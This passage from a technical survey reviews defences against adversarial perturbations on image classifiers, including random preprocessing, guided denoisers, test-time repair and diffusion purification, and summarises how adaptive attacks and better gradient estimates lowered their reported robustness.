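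Although the theorem is about randomness, most of the rise in this example's middle column, from 59.4% to 70.4%, comes from the mismatch between the classifier and its inputs. A preprocessor that always added exactly 1 would raise the figure to 67.7%, which is about three quarters of the full increase. The proof also assumes additive noise and a classifier that can adapt only by moving one threshold, so evidence about deep networks has to come from experiments.

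### Fitting real classifiers to the preprocessor

Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to the input of a ResNet-34 that scored 96.9% on Imagenette. They attacked the system with perturbations of up to 8/255, before and after fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised the system's accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

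They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise as the preprocessor and an attack designed to produce one chosen wrong label. The figures are percentages.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Clean, before fitting | Clean, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
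| 1.00 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

The trade-off is visible in every row, but the zeros don't show a useful defence, because 10.1% accuracy on ten classes is about chance. Fine-tuning did not remove all the protection here, since the attack still failed on most images with noise of 0.50. Training on Gaussian noise can also support a formal guarantee.

In the Imagenette experiment, Gao and colleagues saved computation by running 200 attack steps with one draw each. Before fine-tuning, the attack may have failed partly because the gradients were noisy. Fine-tuning would then have exposed an existing weakness rather than created one, which still counts against the defence. The fall from 70.8% to 6.3% in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests shows how much a poor attack can overstate robustness.

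A developer who wants to keep the preprocessor separate can leave the classifier unchanged, but this lowers accuracy on clean images. Fitting the classifier to the transformations recovers that accuracy, but it ties the classifier to one preprocessor and removes much of the preprocessor's protection. Random resizing and padding avoids the loss of accuracy without any fitting because the classifiers already tolerated small changes in size and position. As expected, it also gave no protection against an adaptive attacker.

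Gao and colleagues point to a gap in this argument as a way forward. High clean accuracy requires the classifier's predictions to stay the same when clean images are transformed, but not when attacked images are. A preprocessor that changed predictions only for attacked images would therefore avoid the trade-off. Swirls and random crops can't do this because they don't distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

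### Recovering the lost accuracy

Training on transformed images doesn't fully restore accuracy on clean images. Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defence scored 89.0% on clean Imagenette images, compared with 95.4% for a normal classifier. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 81.1% and 95.1%.

In *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to recover some of this loss without changing the original classifier. They noticed that a majority vote discards information. In one MNIST test they used pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. Only 78% of clean 8s kept the right label, but the misclassified ones tended to be labelled as the same wrong digits as the attacked 8s.

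Their system therefore classifies many random versions of the image and records the distribution of probabilities for each class. A second, small network, trained only on clean images, predicts the digit from that distribution. Suppose an 8 is classified as 3 in 55% of draws and as 8 in the rest, while real 3s are classified as 3 in 95%. A majority vote would return 3, but the second network can learn that a 55–45 split usually means 8.

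Compared with voting, this raised accuracy on MNIST by 1.7 points for clean images and 5.9 for attacked ones, and on CIFAR-10 by 6.4 and 3.6 points. The attacks targeted only the original classifier, so these results give little evidence of how the method would perform against an adaptive attacker, who could also differentiate through the second network. The second network learns the errors of one classifier under one transformation, so a user who changes either would probably have to retrain it.

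### Repeated attempts and limited queries

Gao and colleagues accept that randomness hinders an attacker who can send only a few queries, because it makes the answers noisy. *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) puts the randomness inside a vision transformer, for instance by processing fewer patches of the image. It reports 92.6% robust accuracy against such attackers, with clean accuracy unchanged at 81.4%. Robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy only if the two were measured on different sets of images, and the robust figure presumably covers only those that the model labelled correctly to begin with.

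However, randomness helps an attacker who can keep trying. If an attacked image fools a random system on 10% of draws, submitting it 20 times gives an 88% chance of at least one success, whereas a deterministic system would return the same answer every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". It also converted several randomised defences into deterministic ones and found that they lost no robustness.

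Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) point out in *Stochastic Security* that a system which returns its average output over all random draws is a deterministic classifier. In practice, the average must include enough draws. With their own randomised purifier, many images received varying labels when they averaged about ten draws, but consistently received the right one at about 150. A tester who uses too few draws may therefore attribute chance errors to the attack.

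A more recent proposal replaces fresh random draws with a secret key. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which concerns files rather than images, notes that attackers can often guess a preprocessor because developers choose from a short list of common steps. Its defence uses an AES-based method to encrypt the file in 16-byte blocks before it reaches the detector. A secret key is consistent with Kerckhoffs' principle, but an ordinary detector can't classify encrypted files, so each new key would require training a new detector.

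## Correctors trained or optimised to undo an attack

A preprocessor that changed the classifier's answer only for attacked images would avoid the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe. One way to build such a corrector is to train a network on pairs of clean and attacked images. Another is to search for a small change to each incoming image that makes it look normal again.

### Training a denoiser through the classifier

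*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) starts with an ordinary denoiser, which estimates the perturbation δ in an attacked image x + δ and subtracts it. Training reduces the average pixel difference between the result and the clean image.

On ImageNet, the denoiser removed much of the perturbation but did not improve the classifier's accuracy. For attacks at 16/255, the average pixel error fell from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it.

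A simplified classifier shows why the direction of the noise left after denoising can matter much more than its size. Suppose the classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values with weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and returns "dog" if the total is positive. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction lowers the total by 3. If a denoiser removes two thirds of each change, the total is still 1 below its original value, which may be enough to flip the label. Random changes of 0.03 per pixel typically shift the total by only 0.03, because most of them cancel out.

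Liao and colleagues call this effect error amplification. To counter it, they measure the error inside the classifier:

L = ‖f_l(g(x + δ)) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where g is the denoiser and f_l is the output of the classifier's layer l. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but gradients pass back through it to the denoiser. One version compares the features from the last convolutional layer, and another compares the logits. A third uses the classification loss, so it needs labelled images.

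The table shows Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. In the last column, the attacker targeted a different network, Inception-v4.

| Defence | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack on another network, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Denoiser, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Denoiser, feature loss | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
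| Denoiser, logit loss | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| Denoiser, classification loss | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| Adversarial training, no denoiser | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

The logit-guided denoiser lowers clean accuracy by only half a percentage point. Its outputs contain more pixel noise than the attacked images, so it doesn't restore the original pixels. In the simplified classifier, this would correspond to adding noise that mostly cancels out but pushes the total back up.

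Training also takes fairly little compute. Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked images from 30,000 clean ones and trained for at most 30 passes through the data. Training the adversarially trained network in the table took about 200 passes through 1.2 million images.

The denoiser is trained through one classifier but can be used with another afterwards. A denoiser trained through Inception-v3 and placed in front of a ResNet gave 77.4% clean accuracy and 71.7% under attack at 16/255, compared with 78.4% and 72.9% for one trained through the ResNet itself. However, the attacks used in training had targeted both classifiers, so the test doesn't show how well the denoiser would work with an entirely new one.

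A version of the method scored 0.953 and won the 2017 competition in which random resizing and padding came second. But all these tests used oblivious attackers. Liao and colleagues call the attacks on their own classifier "white-box", and acknowledge only in a footnote that others would call them oblivious.

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) attacked the denoiser and classifier together with ordinary PGD. The attack needed neither BPDA nor EOT because the denoiser is differentiable and has no randomness. With perturbations of up to 4/255, it reduced accuracy to 0% and could produce a chosen wrong label every time. The paper also reduced accuracy to 0% for a classifier defended by pixel deflection, the random preprocessor that Kou and colleagues used on MNIST.

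*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that the guided denoiser improves robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks.

### Predicting a corrective movement

Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*, tried to undo pixel attacks by rotating, shifting or rescaling the image. They reasoned that attacked images tend to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so a suitable transformation may push them back across it.

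In one experiment, researchers applied random affine transformations to CIFAR-10 images until the classifier gave the right label. A single attempt corrected few attacked images and lowered accuracy on clean ones. With up to 1,000 attempts, the search succeeded for most attacked and clean images. This is weak evidence for a defence, because the search needs the right label to determine when to stop. An attacker could run the same search for a wrong label.

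Li and colleagues also offer a theorem on the existence of corrective transformations. It bounds the difference between a classifier layer's outputs for the corrected and clean images by

LS‖x‖∞ + ‖z‖∞,

where L is a constant that depends on the layer's filter, S is the image size and z is the perturbation. The first term doesn't shrink when the perturbation does, so the bound can be large even for a tiny attack. A corrective transformation exists if the bound is small enough, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is.

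The defence transformer replaces the random search with a prediction. (Despite its name, it is not a transformer in the sense of a network built on attention.) First, a U-Net, the type of network that Liao and colleagues used for denoising, adjusts the image. A spatial transformer network then predicts six numbers θ that determine where each point (u, v) goes:

u′ = θ₁₁u + θ₁₂v + θ₁₃
v′ = θ₂₁u + θ₂₂v + θ₂₃.

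Li and colleagues train both parts on attacked images, using the classification loss of a frozen classifier. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), the training attacks include one-step attacks, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

The next table puts three of their tests side by side. Accuracy is in per cent, and ResNet-56 is the original classifier.

| Change | Dataset | Attack | Before | After |
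|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the corrector, oblivious attacker | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 0.00 | 91.06 |
| Move the corrector from ResNet-56 to VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | One-step | 92.34 | 76.74 |
| Give the attacker full knowledge | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 100 steps | 66.55 | 0.01 |

The corrector works well against attacks like those it trained on, loses some accuracy with a new classifier, and fails against an adaptive attacker. The adaptive attack in the last row had a budget of only 4/255. The guided denoiser did no better in the same test, with 0.06% accuracy. It also lost more accuracy than the defence transformer when moved to VGG-16, where its accuracy under the one-step attack fell from 90.24% to 65.06%.

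The spatial transformer seems to contribute only part of the correction. On its own, it kept 64.18% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 91.06% for the full system, and its clean accuracy was much lower (78.81% against 90.41%). The full system most clearly outperforms the guided denoiser on attacks that deform the image. Under stAdv, one such attack, the full system kept 85.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the denoiser kept 44.71%.

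Some results look too good. On CIFAR-100, the system correctly labelled 75.54% of images after a one-step attack but only 67.22% of clean images. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacked set includes images the classifier would have mislabelled even without the attack, and that the corrector alters these so that the classifier labels them correctly.

Another possible explanation is what Liao and colleagues call label leaking. An attack that computes its gradient from the true label can leave traces of that label in the perturbation, and a corrector trained with the classification loss could learn to use them. Liao and colleagues' own denoiser trained with this loss is also more accurate under attack (75.8% at 4/255) than on clean images (74.9%), though the gap is smaller. If label leaking is the cause, high accuracy under attack partly reflects how well the corrector recognises the attack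 method.

### Training against the whole system

Both correctors learned from perturbations aimed only at the classifier, not at the whole system. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found that such a corrector can make an already robust classifier less robust. In one example, preprocessing increased the average distance between attacked and clean images from 7.51 to 18.68.

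Their remedy is to attack the whole system during training. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a perturbation within 8/255 that changes the system's internal features as much as possible.
2. Pass the attacked image through g and f, and compute the loss.
3. Update g, leaving f unchanged.

The loss has three terms. The first penalises wrong labels, the second keeps the processed image close to the clean one in pixel values, and the third keeps the features of clean and attacked images similar, with more weight on images that are hard for the system to classify. The standard version doesn't train the classifier, despite the name "joint adversarial training". A variant updates both networks during training and then uses the preprocessor with other classifiers.

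The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, under a 40-step adaptive PGD attack at 8/255. The three columns give results for classifiers that had already undergone different kinds of adversarial training. The jointly trained preprocessors learned with a fourth classifier.

| Preprocessor | Standard adversarial training | MMA | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.29 | 43.56 | 48.54 |
| Guided denoiser | 7.86 | 9.09 | 10.97 |
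| Joint training, classifier frozen | 41.65 | 41.73 | 46.75 |
| Joint training, classifier updated | 43.89 | 42.82 | 48.29 |

Joint training avoids almost all of the damage that the guided denoiser causes but adds almost no robustness. The largest gain in accuracy under attack in the table is 0.6 points. The frozen version lowers accuracy under attack by nearly two points with every classifier, though it slightly improves clean accuracy, from 82.38% to 83.65% with the first classifier.

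The method also loses much of the appeal of a separate preprocessor. Training g requires a classifier's weights and a new attack on the whole system in every round. All three classifiers in the experiment had also been adversarially trained, which a preprocessor was supposed to make unnecessary. The preprocessor behaves similarly with all three, so a user can still swap one robust classifier for another, but the experiment doesn't show that it would protect one without adversarial training.

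### Repairing each image with a second objective

A corrector that searches for a repair at test time doesn't have to be trained on particular attacks. But the correct label isn't available at that point, so the corrector needs some other sign that an image is abnormal.

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, use a contrastive loss. They add a small network to the classifier's features and train it on clean images. It learns to give similar outputs for two crops or recolourings of the same image and different outputs for different images. This needs no labels. For outputs z_i and z_j from the same image, the loss is

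−log( exp(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(z_i, z_k)/τ) ),

where cos measures the similarity of two outputs, k runs over the outputs being compared and τ is a constant, here 0.2. Suppose two crops of a dog have similarity 0.9, and a crop of another picture has similarity 0.1 to the first. The loss is then about 0.02. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.5 and 0.3, the loss rises to about 0.31.

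Mao, Chiquier and colleagues found that attacks on the classifier tend to raise the contrastive loss, even though the attacker doesn't target it. Their defence runs the attack procedure in reverse, taking 40 gradient steps to find a change r that lowers this loss. It limits r to twice the attacker's budget, adds it to the attacked image x + δ, and classifies the result. The classifier's weights don't change, but the contrastive network depends on the classifier's features, so a new classifier requires a new contrastive network.

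On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, the repair raised the accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 60.90% to 63.83% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

These attacks ignored the repair. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues argue that a well-informed attacker should do the same. They tested an attacker who maximises

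classification loss − λ × contrastive loss,

so that a larger λ leaves less for the repair to correct. But it also makes the attack on the classifier weaker, and accuracy was lowest at λ = 0. They describe this as a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker and treat the attack at λ = 0 as the best available.

The argument applies only to attackers who use this formula. An attacker can also use BPDA to search for perturbations that survive the repair, which doesn't require a low contrastive loss.

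Their theorem has a similar gap. It shows that using the correct answer to the self-supervised task raises an upper bound on classification accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee that accuracy itself improves.

### Nine test-time defences under stronger attacks

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested this method and eight others that adapt to each input. Seven of the nine change the image, and two change values inside the network. The table shows per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except in the second row, which uses 2/255. The last column shows the time per image relative to the classifier alone.

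| What the defence does | Earlier result | New result | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation inside the network | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Adjusts values in each layer | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first prediction | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Makes altered copies of the image agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
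| Makes a jointly trained discriminator rate the image as clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Lowers an attack detector's score | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Lowers the contrastive loss | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Denoises with a score-based generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

(The 34.5% in the second row is from Croce and colleagues' own reproduction. The original paper reported 50%.)

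Five of the classifiers were already robust. Adding the defence made four of them less robust, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and didn't change the fifth. The defences helped the four weak classifiers, but accuracy stayed below 13% for three of those systems. The generative model raised accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, which is still well below what adversarial training achieves without the extra computation.

The defence that raises the classifier's confidence in its first prediction can improve a test score without correcting any wrong predictions. If the classifier gives an attacked image of a dog a 60% chance of being a cat, the defence changes the image until that chance reaches, say, 99%. The label stays wrong, but the loss becomes nearly flat, so its gradients give an attack little information about how to change the image. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted labels,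 accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defence.

The defence that makes altered copies agree required a different attack. This defence takes five repair steps at each of eleven repair budgets and keeps the best result. Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients at the intermediate and final repaired images, whereas standard BPDA would use only the gradient at the final one. This moved the whole repair process towards a wrong label. With 1,000 steps, their attack reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 3.7%.

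Some of the earlier scores were also too high because AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails to fool the classifier it is attacking. A tester who submits its outputs to the defended system is therefore including clean images, which don't measure robustness. The differential-equation defence had an accuracy of 60.9% on AutoAttack's outputs, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the strongest perturbation for every image, whether or not it had fooled the classifier.

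This also explains why the contrastive repair had seemed stronger against AutoAttack (67.79%) than against the simpler Carlini–Wagner attack (63.83%). When Croce and colleagues ran a better attack on the classifier alone and tested the repaired system on the resulting images, it scored 63.9% and the classifier 59.4%, so the repair appeared to help. With BPDA and 16 random draws per step, the repaired system's accuracy fell to 58.4%. When they removed the randomness from the defence, accuracy fell to 56.4%.

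The contrastive method compares each image with others in the same batch, and Croce and colleagues tested it with batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit the test on one graphics card. They acknowledge that this may weaken the defence, although the smaller batches reproduced the original results under transferred attacks. They also found that the comparison images in the released code had been attacked too. When they used separate images that the attacker couldn't alter, the repair gave no improvement even under transferred attacks.

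The added computation slows down evaluating the defence as well as using it. With 407 times the usual computation, an image that normally takes 10 milliseconds to classify takes about four seconds, and an attack has to repeat this calculation many times. Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra computation could be an advantage if it forced the attacker to use even more, but no robust classifier gained anything from it in the nine results.

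### Restoring equivariance

In *Robust Perception through Equivariance*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) responded with a different objective and included BPDA in their tests. They also disputed the batch size used in the re-evaluation. They reported that, with batches of 400 on ImageNet, the contrastive repair raised accuracy under BPDA from 26.5% to 28.8%.

The new method checks equivariance by transforming an image, computing its features and undoing the transformation on them, which should give the features of the original image. For transformations t_1 to t_k and feature map h, the method tries to increase

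Σ_i cos( t_i⁻¹(h(t_i(x))), h(x) ).

The method uses eight transformations: four changes of size, two rotations of up to 15°, a horizontal flip and a change of colour. A 100-by-100 feature map provides 10,000 positions to compare for each transformation, whereas the contrastive loss compares whole images. The repair takes 20 gradient steps and needs no additional network, so a user can apply it to a new classifier without training anything.

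The ImageNet test used an adversarially trained classifier and attacks at 4/255. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Repair | Clean | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Random noise | 49.4 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Contrastive loss | 49.2 | 29.3 | 28.8 |
| Equivariance | 49.3 | 32.2 | 30.4 |

The equivariance repair raises accuracy by 3.9 points under the BPDA attack but lowers it by 2.2 points on clean images. It improves overall accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally harmful, only when more than about 36% of images are attacked. Adding random noise, with no optimisation, gives 1.5 of the 3.9 points.

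The proposed explanation doesn't fit the ImageNet result well. Mao, Zhang and colleagues measured equivariance before and after the attack, with higher scores meaning a closer match. On street scenes, the score fell from 0.694 to 0.448, and the repair raised it to 0.713. On ImageNet, it was 0.539 for clean images and 0.538 for attacked ones, so there was almost nothing to restore. The repair still raised it to 0.581, above the clean score. The repair may help on ImageNet by disturbing the perturbation more usefully than random noise does.

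On the street-scene task, where the network labels every pixel, the repair helped more on attacked images but also did more harm on clean ones. With an ordinary network, it raised the score under PGD from 1.3 to 30.8 on a 100-point scale, but lowered the clean score from 58.3 to 38.0. Under BPDA, the repaired score was only 11.6. That attack used just ten steps, so a longer one might lower the score further.

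The repair also needs about 100 times the computing time and 26 times the memory in a similar task. Mao, Zhang and colleagues suggest running a detector first and repairing only the images it flags. Detection takes about a tenth as long as the repair and would avoid unnecessary changes to many clean images, but it gives an adaptive attacker another component to fool.

### Does spatial robustness weaken pixel robustness?

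Mao, Zhang and colleagues restore equivariance at test time partly because training a network for it may lower the network's robustness to adversarial perturbations, a finding they attribute to Kamath and colleagues (2021). Singla and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their shift-invariant networks had smaller margins and lower accuracy under PGD.

Other experiments suggest that building symmetry into a network doesn't have to make it less robust to pixel attacks. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reports that its equivariant designs improved this robustness. A parallel design worked best, which the paper attributes to preserving complementary kinds of features. Whether symmetry and robustness conflict may therefore depend on how a network obtains its symmetry and what information it discards in the process.

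The evidence that a network's built-in symmetry protects it against the matching geometric transformations is more consistent. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than ordinary ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) compares versions of the alias-free transformer with and without absolute position information. Keeping that information at test time made the network much more sensitive to adversarial cyclic shifts. The versions behaved more alike on other tests, which suggests that exact shift invariance mainly protects against shifts.

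A restorer adds spatial robustness without retraining the classifier, so it avoids the problem that Kamath and colleagues describe. A tester could check whether the added invariance still weakens the system against pixel attacks by running adaptive PGD on the same classifier with and without the restorer and comparing the accuracies at each perturbation budget.

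## Diffusion models used to purify attacked images

Croce and colleagues re-tested correctors in front of ordinary classifiers, and a generative model that denoised each image did best. Most newer purifiers use diffusion models, which can be trained on clean images alone, without attacks or a classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presented DiffPure, now the standard purifier of this kind.

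### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure handles an incoming image x_a in two steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise up to a chosen time t*, between 0 and 1.
2. Let a pretrained diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps, then pass the result to the classifier.

The noisy image is

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε,

where ε is a fresh random draw for every pixel value. The factor α(t*) equals exp(−∫β(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t*, and β is the rate at which noise enters. As t* grows, α falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades and noise takes its place. The denoising steps also add a little fresh noise, so two runs on the same image return slightly different pictures.

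For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast. When the image is scaled back to full contrast, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 grey levels out of 255, whereas the attack can change each pixel by at most 8.

The attacker's changes can remain detectable after noise is added, even if the noise looks large enough to hide them. They form a coordinated pattern across 3,072 pixel values. If each value moves by 8 grey levels, the pattern's Euclidean length is about 443 grey levels, ten times the typical size of the noise in that direction, so a program that knew the clean image and the pattern could detect it easily. Purification therefore also depends on what the diffusion model does to the pattern when it removes the noise.

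Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images grow steadily closer as t* increases. This does not establish how close they are at t* = 0.1. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x, with high probability, by

‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · C_s,

where δ is the perturbation and γ is half the integral of β up to t*. C depends on the number of pixels and the required probability, and C_s limits the size of the diffusion model's output.

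The last two terms grow with t*, which reflects the loss of image content. But the bound is smallest at t* = 0, where DiffPure returns the attacked image unchanged. At t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the middle term alone is more than seven times the length of an 8/255 perturbation. The theorem describes how adding noise degrades the image, but it doesn't show that the perturbation disappears.

In experiments with a BPDA attack at 8/255, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40%. At higher noise levels, clean accuracy kept falling and robust accuracy eventually fell too, because purification began to erase the object along with the attack. The noise level was also the main factor on web-shop pages shown to AI agents, where *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* found that adapting it to each input added no robustness.

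### The 70.64% result and its gradients

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network, trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy was 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws (EOT). In their comparison, the best network of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data reached 65.24%.

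DiffPure also seemed to handle a wider range of attacks than a network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks. In front of a ResNet-50, it kept 70.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, 70.9% under an ℓ₂ attack and 55.0% under StAdv, which deforms the image. The adversarially trained network kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%.

These scores depended on gradients that were difficult to calculate. DiffPure runs a large network about 100 times per image, and ordinary backpropagation takes too much memory because it stores the intermediate results of every run. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

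Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, removed the same total noise in fewer, larger steps so that they could use ordinary backpropagation. They used this shortened process only to compute gradients and tested the resulting images on the full DiffPure. Accuracy fell to 46.84% under 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step, using the same budget, classifier design and number of images as the original test.

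PGD with adjoint gradients left accuracy at 74.38%, so better gradients lowered accuracy by more than 27 points. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60% in Lee and Kim's tests. *AMRM-Pure* reports that several later studies also found AutoAttack too weak against diffusion purifiers. According to the same paper, the work on ADBM, a purifier proposed in 2024, provided further evidence that PGD with averaged gradients is stronger and helped move evaluations to complete gradients.

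An attacker can obtain complete gradients by checkpointing, which means storing only the image after each denoising step, then recomputing the steps one at a time while working backwards. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) introduced a version of this for purifiers that denoise in discrete steps. To guard against gradients vanishing or exploding across thousands of layers, it also added losses at intermediate timesteps. These push each partly denoised image away from the noisy image from the same timestep of the forward process.

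According to Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88% at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10, although it still used the adjoint method for DiffPure itself. Kassis and colleagues then examined the checkpointing code behind other attacks and found several faults:

- The forward and backward calculations rounded time differently. For one test image at t* = 0.1, the resulting gradient error was as large as the gradient itself.
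- Most attacks averaged over only 10 to 20 random draws, but the average kept becoming noticeably more stable up to about 64.
- For purifiers that consult the original image during denoising, the code left out part of that image's influence on the output.

After fixing these faults, they ran AutoAttack for ten steps with 128 draws per step, again at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10. DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy on 256 images. Its accuracy had been 62.11% under an earlier attack by Liu and colleagues, which supposedly used exact gradients.

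The scores of 46.84%, 46.88% and 48.05% are effectively the same, since a sample of 256 images has a standard error of about three points. Kassis and colleagues quote Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, but the difference is too small to matter here. DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 therefore appears to be a little under 50% when the test purifies each final attacked image once.

### How many random draws to count

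In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that testing a random purifier only once per image hides the risk that an attacker will resubmit the image. Kassis and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the defence, all using AutoAttack at 8/255 on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

| Classifier | Attack steps | Draws per step | What counts as correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | 128 | One run on the final image | 48.05 |
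| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 | 10 | All 20 runs on the final image | 30.86 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 10 | All ten runs at every attack step | 17.19 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 10 | A majority of ten runs | 39.45 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 128 | A majority of 128 runs | 47.72 |

The 17.19% figure overstates the attack's effect because it also reflects chance errors. An attack with 100 steps and ten runs per step can reach 1,000 runs. If DiffPure mislabels a clean image in 1% of runs, it will almost certainly do so at least once in that many. Kassis and colleagues measured clean accuracy as 89.06% using a single run, so their results don't separate chance errors from the attack's effect. The low figure still matters for systems that allow unlimited retries, such as spam filters.

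Majority voting across purification runs removes most of the chance errors. Accuracy was higher with 128 runs than with ten, even though the attacker also averaged over more draws. But 128 runs took about 26.5 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, compared with 5.3 seconds for one run.

### Guidance, noise levels and adversarial training

Some purifiers try to preserve more of the image by pulling each denoised version towards the input. Lee and Kim tested one such method, GDMP, without this guidance and with two measures of similarity to the input. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with attacks at 8/255.

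| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Guidance raised clean accuracy by up to six points but removed most of the robustness, presumably because keeping the output close to an attacked input preserves the attack. Testing with BPDA revealed almost none of this loss, since BPDA treats the purifier's gradient as the identity, which is a poor approximation for diffusion purifiers.

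Guidance can also make the gradients harder to compute. MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67% with a WideResNet-28-10. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradients and averaged over 128 draws, the classifier was right on 2.73% of images if one wrong run counted as a failure, and on 25.78% under majority voting.

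Lee and Kim also found that purification works best with more noise when the attack is stronger. In the original DiffPure tests, the best values of t* were between 0.075 and 0.15. Under PGD with better gradients and a shortened denoising process, robust accuracy kept rising until t* reached about 0.2. They then designed a purifier that adds and removes noise eight times, starting with small amounts and ending with larger ones, and takes a vote over ten runs. It kept 55.82% accuracy under the same PGD attack that reduced DiffPure to 46.84%.

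That is still below the 63.38% accuracy that an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept under AutoAttack. Nie and colleagues had reported gains from putting a purifier in front of such a network, but in Lee and Kim's tests, purification at t* = 0.1 lowered one robust classifier's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

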